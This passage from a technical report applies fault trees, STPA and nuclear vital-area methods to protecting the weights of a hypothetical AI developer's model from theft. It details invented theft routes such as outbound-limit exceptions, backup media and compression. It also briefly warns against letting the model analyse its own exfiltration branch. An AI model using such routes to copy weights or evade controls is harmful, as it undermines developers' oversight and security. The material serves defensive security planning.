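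A fault tree can include such cases, however, and Fernhill's event d already covers a limit that correctly applies a rule that lets too much through. A stronger objection is that building a tree does not prompt analysts to think of these cases. Someone who asks "how could the limit fail?" will probably think of software faults and intruders before sensible exceptions made over a year. Weight theft also has a clearer end point than loss of control, because the copy is complete on a particular day.

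The alternative methods also have gaps. Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause harm, to find the pattern of weakening safeguards. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover someone trying to get past the safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues call their results exploratory and expect that other analysts could reach different ones from the same sources.

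### The rival method, STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, starts from how people and machines control a system instead of how its parts fail. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions to each part of the system and what information comes back.
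3. Ask how each instruction could be unsafe. Someone might not give it, give it when it causes harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each of these could happen.

Suppose Fernhill's security team can cut the research cluster's outside connection. The team might not cut it during a theft, might cut it too late, or might restore it too soon. It might also cut the connection when nothing is wrong, which could lead researchers to move their work to a less protected machine. In the fourth step, analysts look for reasons these failures might happen. The team might cut the connection late because an alarm sat in a queue overnight, or because nobody on duty had the authority to interrupt an expensive training run.

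Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument for an internal company AI agent that might leak sensitive code. He listed 18 hazards and examined four unsafe control actions in detail. The causes he found were technical, human and organisational. In one scenario, security staff lacked the authority to enforce a shutdown that research managers opposed. In another, the system had no way to confirm that a safeguard had worked. Carlucci and colleagues, also using STPA, found that a correct order to stop an AI system could come too late because of slow procedures or delayed information.

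These findings show that STPA can suggest causes that a list of component failures might omit. They don't show that it finds more than a well-built fault tree, because neither study compared the two methods directly. Mylius says that other systematic methods might have led to similar results, and the sketch he started from was not meant to be exhaustive. He also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a real system. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the incidents concerned the reliability of Google's services, not theft.

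Analysts can use fault trees and STPA together. Touzet and colleagues treat both as adaptable to advanced AI. In *Technique for Managing STPA Results in Physical Security Applications*, Sandt, Williams and Aldemir propose using STPA to inform the fault-tree-based process that nuclear sites use to decide which areas to protect. They note a common criticism of STPA, that it produces many results without showing which matter most, and suggest ranking areas by how often they appear. This ranking has the same weakness as counting how many cut sets contain an event, since an area could appear often only because the analysts described it in more detail.

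Fernhill could use STPA to look for missing events and the fault tree to work out how they combine. For example, the analysts could add an event q, "nobody cuts the connection before the copy is complete", to the live branch. The cut set {c, d} would become {c, d, q}, and the reasons they found with STPA for a late response would go below q. If pressure to finish a training run could both delay the response and lead administrators to relax the outbound limit, the analysts would also add that pressure as a common cause of d and q. The theft would then again need only two events, hostile code on the research cluster and pressure to finish a training run.

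## How nuclear plants use cut sets to decide what to guard

Nuclear engineers have used cut sets against deliberate attackers since the 1970s. They use a procedure called vital area identification to work out which parts of a plant to lock and guard against sabotage. The procedure doesn't require an estimate of how likely an attack is, so it is a useful precedent for Fernhill, even though it deals with sabotage and not theft.

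### How the method developed

In January 1978, an NRC guideline for reviewers classified almost all of a nuclear plant's safety equipment as vital. Protecting all of it would have been expensive and hindered the plant's staff. Researchers at Sandia, a US government laboratory, were already looking for a more selective approach, and *Fault Tree Analysis for Vital Area Identification* (Varnado and Ortiz, June 1979) set one out. Reactors have several backups for each important safety function, so a saboteur usually has to disable more than one system. A plant can therefore prevent a radioactive release by protecting only some of its equipment, provided it chooses the right equipment.

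*Vital Area Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Varnado and Haarman, 1980) reported that analysts had already applied the method to about 30 US plants. They later applied it to the rest.

Official acceptance of the selective approach took longer. An NRC committee recommended it in 1985, but the NRC did not formally adopt it, according to *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees* (Varnado and Whitehead, 2008). The NRC returned to the idea in 1999, but the September 11 attacks disrupted its plans for a new rule. Varnado and Whitehead wrote updated guidance for the NRC when companies began applying to build new reactors. The current international guidance is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024), which replaced a 2012 guide.

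### From sabotage acts to guarded rooms

The versions differ in detail, but they all follow roughly these steps:

1. Define the consequence to prevent. For a reactor, this is serious damage to the core or sabotage of the used fuel.
2. Build a fault tree of the sabotage acts that could cause it, usually by adapting the plant's safety analysis.
3. Remove any acts that the assumed adversary could not carry out.
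4. Replace each remaining act with the area or areas where someone could do it.
5. Solve the tree. Its minimal cut sets are now combinations of areas that a saboteur would have to enter, known as target sets.
6. Take the dual of the tree to find the prevention sets, each of which is a list of areas that would be enough to guard.
7. Choose one prevention set. Its members become the plant's vital areas.

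In the second step, Varnado and Whitehead keep the logic of the safety analysis and ignore its probabilities. A water tank hardly ever bursts by accident, so safety analysts may leave that failure out, but someone with explosives could easily cause it. Analysts have to put such failures back in the sabotage tree, which Varnado and Whitehead also tell them to solve without truncation.

The fourth step often turns one event into several. In an example from Varnado and Whitehead, a saboteur can cut the control power to an emergency generator from the battery room, the switchgear room, the reactor control room or the cable spreading room. The event becomes an OR gate with four areas beneath it. Guarding rooms can't stop an act that someone could carry out from outside the site, so analysts assume that such an act has already happened. They therefore always assume that the plant has lost its outside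 power supply.

Listing areas instead of acts makes the list of combinations much shorter. Varnado and Ortiz found millions of combinations of sabotage acts at a typical plant but usually no more than about 100 combinations of areas, because thousands of different acts may require entry to the same two rooms. Each plant they studied had 20 to 40 vital areas, including three to seven where a saboteur could cause a release without going anywhere else.

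This simplification assumes that an adversary who gets into a room can do everything there that is within their ability. Varnado and Ortiz also ignored the order of events and assumed the saboteur would act in the most harmful order. Both assumptions make the analysis more cautious.

### Two pumps and a cable room

Suppose a reactor has lost its outside power and depends on two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core. A saboteur has to disable both, so the tree has one minimal cut set, of order 2.

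The pumps are in separate rooms, R and S, but their power cables run through the same cable room, C. A saboteur can disable the first pump from R or C, and the second from S or C. Replacing the two events with these areas gives

(R + C)(S + C) = RS + C.

The target sets are {R, S} and {C}. The saboteur still has to cut both cables but has to enter only one room, so a cut set of order 2 has become one of order 1. The algebra is the same as for Fernhill's identity system, but here the common cause is a room.

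The dual is C(R + S), so the plant can guard either {C, R} or {C, S}. If it guards C and R, a saboteur can still enter room S and wreck the second pump, but the first pump keeps the core cool.

The choice between the two sets depends on how guarding each would affect the plant. Varnado and Whitehead point out that locked doors can delay operators in an emergency and that gunfire can damage equipment. They also suggest comparing the cost of protecting each set and the reliability of its equipment. If operators often have to reach the first pump in a hurry, the plant might prefer to guard C and S. One set will rarely be best in every respect, so someone has to weigh the advantages of each.

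The plant could also move the second pump's cable to a different room, D. The formula becomes (R + C)(S + D), and every target set now has two rooms. The plant still has to guard two rooms, either {R, C} or {S, D}, but a saboteur who gets into one of them can no longer stop both pumps from there.

### Asking for two layers of protection

Varnado, in *Vital Area Identification for Nuclear Facilities*, calls an ordinary prevention set "level 1" because it contains at least one member of every minimal cut set. Youngblood and Le Blanc used a stricter requirement, level 2, which calls for at least two prevented events in every cut set. This requirement comes from top event prevention analysis, a technique they date to the late 1980s, when engineers wanted to choose which equipment in a facility should receive special care.

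For a cut set with three events, A, B and C, level 2 requires preventing A and B, A and C, or B and C. The analyst lists these options for every cut set, joins the cut sets' requirements with AND and simplifies the result. Level 2 is impossible for a cut set with only one event. In the pump example, no choice of guarded rooms gives two layers of protection against someone who gets into the cable room. After the plant moves the second cable, it can reach level 2, but only by guarding all four rooms.

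Blanchard, Youngblood and Diaconesea (2024), in *Multiattribute Risk Analysis Techniques in a Cyber Security Application*, used the technique to work out which digital equipment in a plant is worth protecting from cyber attack. They invented a plant, Grizzly Gulch, by combining features of several real ones. To keep the work manageable, they considered only attacks that would open or close the plant's circuit breakers at the wrong time. These attacks added 451 events to the model and raised the number of minimal cut sets from 36,000 to 7.5 million, even with the longest and least likely sets left out.

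The team required level 2 protection against core damage and found a prevention set containing 149 of the 451 events. They also wanted to keep the plant generating electricity, but a single event could disable some of the systems this depends on, so they settled for level 1. The prevention set for generation had 56 events, 38 of which were also in the first set.

To test the result, the team assumed that protection worked perfectly for the chosen events and that an attack caused all the others.

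| Situation | Core damage, per million years | Reactor shutdowns, per year |
|---|---|---|
| No cyber attack | 9 | 0.58 |
| Attack, with only the chosen events protected | 300 | 36 |
| Attack, with a few more events protected | 25 | 0.65 |

The chosen events were not enough to bring the risk close to normal, even though they met the requirement for every cut set in the analysis. One likely reason is that level 2 counts all prevented events equally, however unreliable they are. The team brought the risk close to normal by protecting ten more events for core damage and seven more for shutdowns. The total for core damage was then 159 of 451 events, or about a third.

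Blanchard and colleagues picked the extra events by calculating how much each one contributed to the total risk, which requires accident frequencies and equipment failure rates. Fernhill has no equivalent figures, so it could copy the first part of the analysis but not the correction. They also acknowledge that they did not analyse common causes and that no real protection is perfect, but they consider it extremely pessimistic to assume that every unprotected event occurs.

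In a companion report, *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin*, Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024) propose using an attack's difficulty in place of its likelihood. The plant would decide how hard each kind of attack should be, setting the highest requirement for attacks with the worst consequences, and then choose protections to match. But Youngblood and his colleagues say they don't yet have a practical measure of difficulty for cyber attacks. RAND's attacker classes could serve as a rough measure for Fernhill. Since all of Fernhill's cut sets lead to the same consequence, they should all have to meet the same standard.

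### Criticisms and replies

Vital area identification depends heavily on the plant's safety analysis. Williams, Clark and colleagues (2023) object in *Toward a New Approach for Vital Area Identification for Cutting-Edge Nuclear Facilities* that the method assumes analysts have found every relevant starting event. In their example, a steam turbine system can lose its water supply. The safety analysis may point to the turbine building but omit the cooling tower, where an attacker could cause the same problem. This difficulty is greater for new reactor designs cooled by natural processes such as gravity, because engineers have not agreed on how to include those processes in a safety analysis.

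Varnado and Whitehead had already warned that safety analyses omit some sabotage acts. They tell analysts to look for the missing acts by studying similar plants, reviewing the equipment and working backwards from the release. But they say that equipment reviews and working backwards should not usually be the main approach if the safety documents are adequate, so the safety analysis still strongly influences what analysts find. Williams and colleagues would start from the functions that keep radioactive material contained and work down, and would add STPA to look for further causes. They describe their early results as positive but want to try the approach on more complicated cases.

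Youngblood and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a list of cut sets complete, but argue that plants are better off with a model than without one. They add that it may be easier to list everything success requires, since an engineer can list what a pump needs in order to run without knowing every way it could fail. This is a good reply for a reactor, where one working cooling system may be enough.

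Another criticism is that the method considers too few kinds of harm. Sandt and colleagues point out that plant owners also want to keep their equipment working and protect their income and reputation. They mention an intrusion at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site, that had consequences even though the intruders did not reach the vital areas. They also mention an attack on fresh fuel at the Surry power plant, which had consequences even though the rules did not require the plant to treat that area as vital. Williams and colleagues add that the method treats all core damage as equally bad, although some accidents would release far more radiation than others.

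These objections are mostly about the choice of top event. Blanchard and colleagues included lost electricity generation without changing the method, and the IAEA recommends stronger protection where the possible release is greater. However, each additional kind of harm may add to the list of areas to guard.

The method can also miss interactions between areas. Evans (2020), in *Using Vital Area Identification Insights in Sabotage Security Effectiveness Evaluation*, warns that studying a plant one area at a time can make sabotage in each area look independent, when equipment in several areas may rely on the same support system. A burst pipe can also flood the room next door. The IAEA recommends that safety, security, design and operating staff walk through the plant together to look for such links. This should help, but it depends on what they notice. Sandia National Laboratories' *An Introduction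 to Vital Area Identification* (2005), a training course, says that success depends more on the specialists' skill and knowledge than on the method.

Decades of use show that analysts can apply the method to very large plants. This record is much weaker evidence that the resulting lists of areas are complete, because an omission may stay hidden until someone tries to exploit it.

### What Fernhill can borrow

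The IAEA suggests that its process may also suit facilities with other "high value assets". Filtering by adversary is the easiest part of the process to adopt. If Fernhill had to withstand only OC3, it could remove the two events its analysts rated OC4, the failure of the outbound limit (d) and the breach of the key-storage device (k). The formula T = d(ab + c) + e(a + k) would then shrink to ae, the one theft they had already found within OC3's reach. Fernhill should keep the unfiltered tree, as nuclear analysts do, so that it can restore events if the threat changes.

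Fernhill would need to be careful about what it removes, though. Event d covers accidental faults as well as attacks, and an OC3 attacker could exploit a fault even if it couldn't cause one. Varnado and Whitehead don't require analysts to assume that equipment happens to fail during an attack. Leaving out such failures is riskier for Fernhill, because a thief can wait for one.

Replacing events with locations also works for intruders who have to enter a building. Suppose that the administrator and the second approver work in the same office, and that an intruder there could use both of their computers. The analysts assign the six events to five places:

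| Events | Place where an intruder could cause them |
|---|---|
| a and b | Office (O) |
| c | Machine hall (H) |
| d | Network control room (N) |
| e | Backup building (B) |
| k | Key room (K) |

The formula becomes N(O + H) + B(O + K). Its target sets are {N, O}, {H, N}, {B, O} and {B, K}. The theft that needed three events, {a, b, d}, now needs entry to only two places, because the two approvals are no longer separate obstacles. Fernhill might move the second approver to another office.

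The prevention sets are {B, N}, {K, N, O}, {B, H, O} and {H, K, O}. As at a nuclear plant, guarding any one set would be enough in theory, and Fernhill could compare their costs and their effects on its researchers' work. The smallest set is the backup building and the network control room, but guarding another set might interfere less with daily work.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Many attackers would never enter any of these places. They could instead steal an administrator's password, deceive the approver by phone and run code over the network. Under the nuclear rule, analysts must assume that any act possible from outside has already happened, so a, b and c all become true. The formula then reduces to N + B, so entering either the network control room or the backup building is enough for a theft. If an outsider could also switch off the outbound limit, the formula would always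 be true, and no set of guarded rooms would protect Heron.

Fernhill could handle this by treating sections of its network as areas, since it can refuse people entry to those too. But a settings change can open a new way into a network overnight, whereas adding a door to a concrete wall takes longer and is easier to notice. The IAEA covers the choice of cyber attack targets in separate guidance. It also deals separately with the theft of nuclear material, so even in the nuclear industry, vital area identification is not the method for deciding what thieves might take.

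Spare pumps make a reactor easier to protect, but extra copies make Heron harder to protect. If a reactor has five pumps and needs only one, a saboteur must disable all five, so the plant can stay safe by protecting one pump and everything it relies on. If Fernhill has five copies of Heron, a thief needs to steal only one, so Fernhill must protect them all. An extra pump lengthens an existing cut set, while an extra copy adds new cut sets. The argument that it is easier to list what success requires therefore helps Fernhill less, because success means that every copy stays where it should.

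A theft may also go unnoticed. Protections around vital areas are meant to detect intruders and delay them until guards arrive, and operators may still be able to prevent a radioactive release after the first act of sabotage. Heron would keep running normally after a theft, so an alarm might come only when it was too late to recover the copy.

Finally, nuclear analysts begin with drawings, lists of which systems depend on each other and a safety analysis that other engineers have checked. Varnado and Ortiz estimated that a detailed tree for a large facility took several person-months to build from scratch, but only a few weeks with standard trees for common reactor types. AI developers have no comparable safety models. Their systems also change much faster than a reactor, whose basic layout may stay the same for 40 years or more. Fernhill would have to recheck its list of areas whenever a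 team moved a copy or connected a new machine.

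## Recording the analysis so that others can check it

The people who recheck Fernhill's tree next year may not be the ones who drew it. They could recalculate the cut sets from the diagram alone but couldn't tell whether the analysts had a good reason for each gate. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on fault trees lists this as a disadvantage of the method, because a diagram discourages analysts from stating the assumptions behind each gate. It recommends keeping careful written notes with the diagram.

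### What the record should contain

The international standard for the method, IEC's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2006), has separate clauses on labelling events and on the report. NASA's *The Team Approach to Fault-Tree Analysis* recommends that teams document their objectives, the structure of the tree and any follow-up tasks, and that they keep a database of the system's configuration, timelines, possible causes and the evidence for or against each cause.

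An analysis of weight theft also has to describe the attacker and every copy of the model. The table lists the main parts of Fernhill's record, each with a question a second team might ask about it.

| Part of the record | Fernhill's entry | A question it lets others ask |
|---|---|---|
| Top event | Full wording, with the tests for "usable" and "approved" | Is a copy that scores 6% below Heron really harmless? |
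| Version and date | Tree 1.0, 15 December 2026, with the system versions it covers | What has changed since then? |
| Inventory of copies | Five places, and how staff searched for others | Did the search include test machines? |
| Assumed adversary | OC4, possibly inside the network already | Why not OC5? |
| Gate justifications | A sentence or two for each gate | Do the live systems have another way out? |
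| Excluded events | Each event with the reason for leaving it out | Does the reason still hold? |
| Undeveloped events | Each event with the missing information | Who is trying to get that information? |
| Dissent | Each expert's rating and reasons | Would the result change if the minority were right? |

One AND gate joins the failure of the outbound limit (d) to the ways of getting readable weights. Fernhill justifies this gate in writing: according to a network map dated 1 December, every connection out of the live systems passes through the limit. If a reviewer finds a maintenance line that bypasses the limit and is missing from the map, the justification is wrong and the tree needs another branch. Without the written justification, the reviewer might have assumed that the analysts knew about the line and had a reason to ignore it.

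### A full entry for one event

Each basic event also needs its own entry. This is the one for event d, and its details are as invented as the company.

| Field | Entry for event d |
|---|---|
| Definition | While someone has the weights in readable form, the outbound limit lets a usable copy leave before anyone stops it. This covers faults, wrong instructions and a setting that is too high. The smallest usable copy is assumed to be 125 gigabytes. |
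| Evidence | In November 2026 the limit stopped 57 of 60 trial transfers. The other three left under exceptions made for the cloud partner. |
| Lowest attacker level | OC4 to cause a failure, because the limit has its own equipment and administrators. A lower class could exploit an accidental failure. |
| Dissent | One of three analysts chose OC3 because of the exceptions. |
| Controls | Hardware-enforced limit, two people to approve a change of setting, alarm on weekly totals |
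| Known shared causes | Pressure to finish a training run could loosen both this limit and the second approver's checks (b). The identity system is not a shared cause, because the limit's administrators sign in separately. |
| Owner | Head of network security |
| Confidence | Medium |
| Review if | Someone adds an exception, the supplier changes, a trial transfer gets out in a new way, or research shows that a smaller copy would be usable |

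The testers tried only the kinds of transfer they could think of, so the trial result of 95% is not the chance of stopping an OC4 attacker. Listing the evidence separately from the attacker level lets a reviewer accept one and dispute the other. The entry lists the owner by job title so that it still makes sense when staff change.

Confidence is also separate from difficulty. An analyst may be very sure that an event is easy, or have only a vague impression that it is hard. The second case deserves more attention, because Fernhill may be relying on that event being hard.

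### Impossible, too difficult or not examined

A table of results often puts every event that the analysts left out in one column. This merges three judgements with very different consequences. Suppose that Fernhill's analysts considered these events:

- **f:** Someone takes a medium from the old backup store. They judged this impossible, because Fernhill destroyed all the media there in 2025.
- **g:** Someone reads a backup without the key by breaking the encryption. They judged this to be beyond an OC4 attacker.
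- **h:** A copy leaves the partner's cloud site. Nobody has examined this.

| Judgement | Where the cut sets belong | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | {a, f} and {f, k} go in an appendix, with the reason | Someone finds a surviving drive |
| Beyond the assumed adversary | {e, g} goes in a separate list headed "OC5 only" | Fernhill plans for OC5, or breaking the encryption becomes easier |
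| Not examined | {h} stays on the main list, marked "not examined" | Someone analyses the partner's site |

If Fernhill left out all three undeveloped events, its managers would see only the four familiar cut sets and might think that preventing d and e was enough. With {h} and the other two on the list, they can see that preventing d and e blocks only the thefts somebody has analysed.

"Impossible" should be a rare entry, reserved for events that a checkable fact rules out. "Nobody would go to that much trouble" is a judgement about the attacker, so it belongs in the second row. The term "primary event" can also blur the distinction. IEC's *Fault tree analysis (FTA)* (2023), a committee draft of the standard's next edition, uses it for everything at the bottom of a tree, including basic events, undeveloped events and events developed elsewhere. An analyst who uses the term should say which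 kind they mean.

Carlucci and colleagues handled missing information similarly in their study of AI companies' published safety frameworks. Where the documents didn't specify who was responsible for a task, they recorded an explicit absence instead of guessing. They then planned to check each requirement against other evidence, mark it "evidenced", "violated" or "unknown", and turn every "unknown" into a request for disclosure. Fernhill could likewise turn event h into a list of questions for its partner.

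### When to revise the tree

Fernhill numbers each version of its tree. After every revision, the analysts solve the tree again and list the cut sets that have appeared or disappeared. Four kinds of news should prompt them to do this:

- **A new copy** adds a branch under the top gate, unless an existing branch already covers that place.
- **A new supplier** may add no events at all but still create a common cause, so the analysts check what the inputs of each AND gate now share.
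- **An incident**, at Fernhill or elsewhere, may follow a route that the tree lacks.
- **A technical advance** may make an event easier without any change at Fernhill.

Brown and colleagues' January 2026 compression result is an advance of the last kind. They estimated that compression might cut the time a theft takes from months to days, because the thief can move a much smaller file. The estimate comes from a simple model that assumes a system the size of GPT-4, a thief who already has readable weights, and a defender with a fixed chance of noticing each day. If that chance is p and the transfer takes T days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

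Take the earlier example of an outbound limit that delays the full file by 160 days and a copy one-sixteenth the size by ten. The formula gives these results:

| Chance of noticing the theft each day | Full file leaves unnoticed | Compressed copy leaves unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85% | 99% |
| 1% | 20% | 90% |
| 5% | Less than 0.1% | 60% |

With a 5% chance of detection each day, Fernhill would almost certainly notice a theft of the full file but would miss most thefts of the compressed copy. If an older version of its tree had relied on those 160 days, the analysts would have had to treat d as already true. An attacker's code on the live systems would then be enough by itself, as it is on the day the limit is off for maintenance. Because nobody at Fernhill would have changed anything, the analysts would have found this problem only if an entry stated the assumed size of a usable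 copy.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the extra risk of discovery when an attacker becomes more active, and that compressing the weights might itself be noticed. These limits, and the small size of the models they tested, are good reasons to record medium confidence, but not to keep the old assumption about size.

Brown and colleagues also tested a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the developer stored a copy. The mark survived some further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. If a marked copy of Heron turned up, Fernhill could find out which place in its inventory the copy came from, and so which branch to correct first.

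### Recording disagreement

Carlucci and colleagues consider differences between analysts normal for qualitative safety methods, which make analysts' judgements open to checking but still depend on them. Fernhill can make this checking easier by having its analysts record their ratings separately before discussing them and keeping the original ratings alongside the agreed one.

The record should also state what follows if the dissenting analyst's OC3 rating for d is correct. In that case, {c, d} and {a, b, d} are both within OC3's reach. The rating of the whole tree doesn't change today, because {a, e} is already at OC3. But if Fernhill later put its backup media beyond OC3's reach, the tree would require an OC4 attacker under the majority's rating of d and only an OC3 attacker under the dissenting one. Fernhill should settle the rating of d before it announces that the new protection has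 raised its security level.

Eze, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis*, did this kind of check on a larger scale. They ranked an intruder's likely targets using 66 different sets of weights for the factors in the ranking. Their choice of target was stable when strategic value received at least 20% of the weight in a single building, or at least 50% in a complex of several buildings. A reader who disagrees with the team's weights can use these thresholds to check whether other weights could change the choice of target.

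Some differences between two teams' lists of cut sets are only about the level of detail. The Ministry of Defence mentions a rule of thumb for major hazards, under which cut sets of one or two events need more safeguards and those of three or four may need further study. A cut set can move from the first group to the second just because an analyst split one of its events, so the teams should agree on what counts as one event before they compare their lists.

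### Trees written by software

Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, describe DefenseWeaver, which uses language models to build attack trees for car components. They presented it at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026. The user supplies a detailed diagram of the system, the attacker's goal and the possible entry points. The software traces every route from an entry point to the target and breaks each route into pieces containing one component and its connections. One language-model agent writes a small tree for each piece, another joins the trees and sends back any that don't fit, and a third rates the attacks. The ratings combine the same way as Fernhill's attacker levels.

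In four automotive projects, the software's suggestions led to 11 attack paths that the team confirmed with tests on real vehicles. The manufacturers and suppliers have since fixed them. Yang and colleagues compared the software's trees with those of seven security experts for six systems. On a four-point scale, the software's trees averaged 2.73 for novelty, compared with 1.33 for the experts' trees. For how well the tree matched the actual system, the software averaged 3.71 and the experts 2.58. The software took about 26 seconds per tree, while the experts took 36 minutes. Some experts included components that didn't exist or missed a difference between two similar cars.

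The 11 confirmed paths are strong evidence that the software can find real attacks. They don't show how many attacks it missed, because nobody had a complete list to compare them with. The experts who scored the trees had also drawn the competing ones. But none scored their own, and the team hid which trees came from the software.

DefenseWeaver would have other limits at Fernhill. It needs every component and connection in its diagram, so it would not find the forgotten copy on a test machine. It was tested on electronic systems, which provides little evidence about bribed employees or approvers who give in to pressure. Yang and colleagues also note that formally establishing whether an attack tree is correct remains an open problem. A complete diagram of Fernhill's defences would be useful to a thief, so the company would have to be careful about where it ran the software. Fernhill should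 also avoid relying on Heron to write the branch about Heron's own actions.

Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *GARAGE*, tested where such software is weakest by having eight language models reconstruct four known attacks on cars, ten times each. They first removed the documents about each attack from the database the models could consult. The models' attack plans covered the attacker's method of entry 95% of the time and the final effect on the vehicle 99% of the time, but covered running the attacker's code, which depended on details of the particular car, only 15% of the time. One of the eight models also judged the answers. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can deduce a private setting that nobody has given it. Fernhill's staff should expect to correct the middle steps of a generated tree more than the method of entry or the final effect.

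Pi and colleagues also found that the models scored about as well without the database, but the database let a reader trace each step to a report or a known flaw. This matters for Fernhill's record because an event without evidence is hard to accept or dispute. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes another tree generator, warns that language models can invent attack steps that don't apply, and that a language model checking the result may miss the same errors as the one that wrote it.

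People need time to check trees even when the trees are sound. In *SynAT* (2026), analysts rejected 19 of 121 trees that software had built from online discussions. Thirteen described attacks already in the company's database, and the other six were hard to understand.

### Scrutiny and secrecy

A complete record would help thieves as well as reviewers. For this reason, Sandia National Laboratories treats a nuclear plant's vital areas and their protective measures as sensitive, and the IAEA's guidance has a section on keeping such information secure. Fernhill's list of cut sets is at least as sensitive, since each cut set is a short plan for stealing Heron. But people who didn't draw the tree still need to be able to read it so that they can find mistakes in it.

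Fernhill could publish a summary and restrict access to the full record, including the tree, cut sets, ratings and test results. The summary would include the top event, the assumed adversary, the date, the number of undeveloped events, who reviewed the analysis and whether they disagreed. Fernhill could also publish a digital fingerprint of the full record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. After an incident, investigators could use it to confirm that they were reading the original analysis, but not to judge the quality of that analysis.

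Some information that outsiders need is of little use to an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents from AI developers didn't identify who had the authority to pause or restrict a system, or who was responsible for reporting incidents. A company could name those roles without exposing a weakness in its defences.

The public still has to trust that someone competent has read the restricted version. The nuclear industry has long used peer review for this. The UK's Nuclear Institute lists it as a step in a security vulnerability assessment, between writing the report and drawing conclusions. Countries can also invite reviewers through the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service. The Stanley Center's *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (2016) recommends linking these reviews with national assessments and involving operators. Fernhill could let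 a few outside evaluators read the full tree on its premises.

At least one outside reviewer needs to see the full record. Giving each reviewer only one branch would limit the harm from a leak but make shared causes harder to find. Fernhill should also store the record away from the network it describes, because an intruder on that network might find it.

### Using the tree in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which discusses AI systems with physical bodies, describes it as connecting a limited claim to arguments, assumptions and evidence. The claim should name the version of the system and the conditions in which it applies. Fernhill's could be built around the prevention set {d, e}:

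> **Claim:** During 2027, no attacker of class OC4 or below will obtain a usable copy of Heron by any route analysed in version 1.0 of the tree.
>
> 1. The outbound limit will hold. *Evidence: trial transfers and checks of the settings.*
> 2. Nobody will take a backup medium. *Evidence: counts of the drives and tests of the guards.*
> 3. Preventing both events blocks every analysed cut set. *Evidence: the calculation.*

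A second team that accepts the gates can be certain of the third point by repeating the calculation. The first two points are predictions. Three of the 60 trial transfers got out, so a reviewer should reject the first point until Fernhill has closed the exceptions and repeated the trials. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly treats tests, structured expert judgement and formal methods such as theorem proving as separate types of evidence. Labelling each piece of evidence by type should stop readers from assuming that the predictions are as certain as the calculation.

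The words "by any route analysed" are essential. Without them, Fernhill would be claiming that Heron is safe from theft altogether, which requires a fourth point, that the tree contains every route that matters. Separate teams and attack exercises can support that point but cannot prove it, and the three undeveloped events already count against it. Fernhill should argue the broader claim separately, so that reviewers can accept the narrow claim even if they reject the broader one.

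*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also warns against combining evidence without checking whether the pieces could fail for the same reason. If the same team ran the trial transfers and counted the drives, its carelessness could undermine the first two points. The case should state which changes would require a new assessment. If a smaller usable copy made the outbound limit inadequate, the first point would fail and {d, e} could no longer support the claim. Fernhill would then have to build its argument on {a, c, e}, {b, c, e} or {a, c, k}, the prevention sets that don't rely on the limit, and collect new evidence for each event in the set it chose.

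## Choosing controls and setting security requirements

Fernhill's choice between prevention sets depends on what each one costs and how well its controls work. So far the tree has shown only which sets would be enough if every control worked perfectly.

### What each prevention set costs

Suppose Fernhill's staff estimate the yearly cost of preventing each event, including researchers' lost working time. The invented figures, in millions of dollars, are 4 for the administrator's account (a), 2 for the second approver (b), 5 for hostile code (c), 3 for the outbound limit (d), 2 for the backup media (e) and 3 for the key-storage device (k).

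| Events prevented | Sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| {d, e} | 3 + 2 | 5 |
| {b, c, e} | 2 + 5 + 2 | 9 |
| {a, d, k} | 4 + 3 + 3 | 10 |
| {a, c, e} | 4 + 5 + 2 | 11 |
| {a, c, k} | 4 + 5 + 3 | 12 |

The cheapest set is {d, e}. The set {b, c, e} would be cheaper only if the outbound limit cost more than 7, over twice the estimate. {d, e} is also the only set that Fernhill would not have to extend to cover the identity system (i).

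Adding up costs this way assumes that each event needs its own control, but one control may work on several events. If a single insider-threat programme costing 3 could deal with both corrupt approvers and corrupt backup staff, {b, c, e} would cost 8 instead of 9. The analysts should therefore price whole plans before comparing them.

Blocking every cut set at two points means preventing a, c, d, e and k, which costs 17. That is more than three times the cost of preventing just d and e, and only 2 less than the cost of preventing all six events.

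None of these plans covers the undeveloped events. Once Fernhill has paid for d and e, it might do better to spend its next million on examining the partner's cloud site than on a third control, because a copy of the weights leaving that site would be a theft even if no other event occurred.

### Controls that only reduce the risk

Real controls sometimes fail, and how often depends on who is attacking. When RAND (2024) announced *Securing AI Model Weights*, it gave the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of success, and the most capable state more than 80%.

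Suppose each of Fernhill's controls has an independent 10% chance of failing during one OC4 operation, and every event without a control occurs. With {d, e}, a theft happens if either control fails, so its probability is 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

| Events with a control | Cost | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| d, e | 5 | 19% |
| b, c, e | 9 | 27% |
| a, d, e, k | 12 | 12% |
| a, c, d, e, k | 17 | 4% |
| All six | 19 | 3% |

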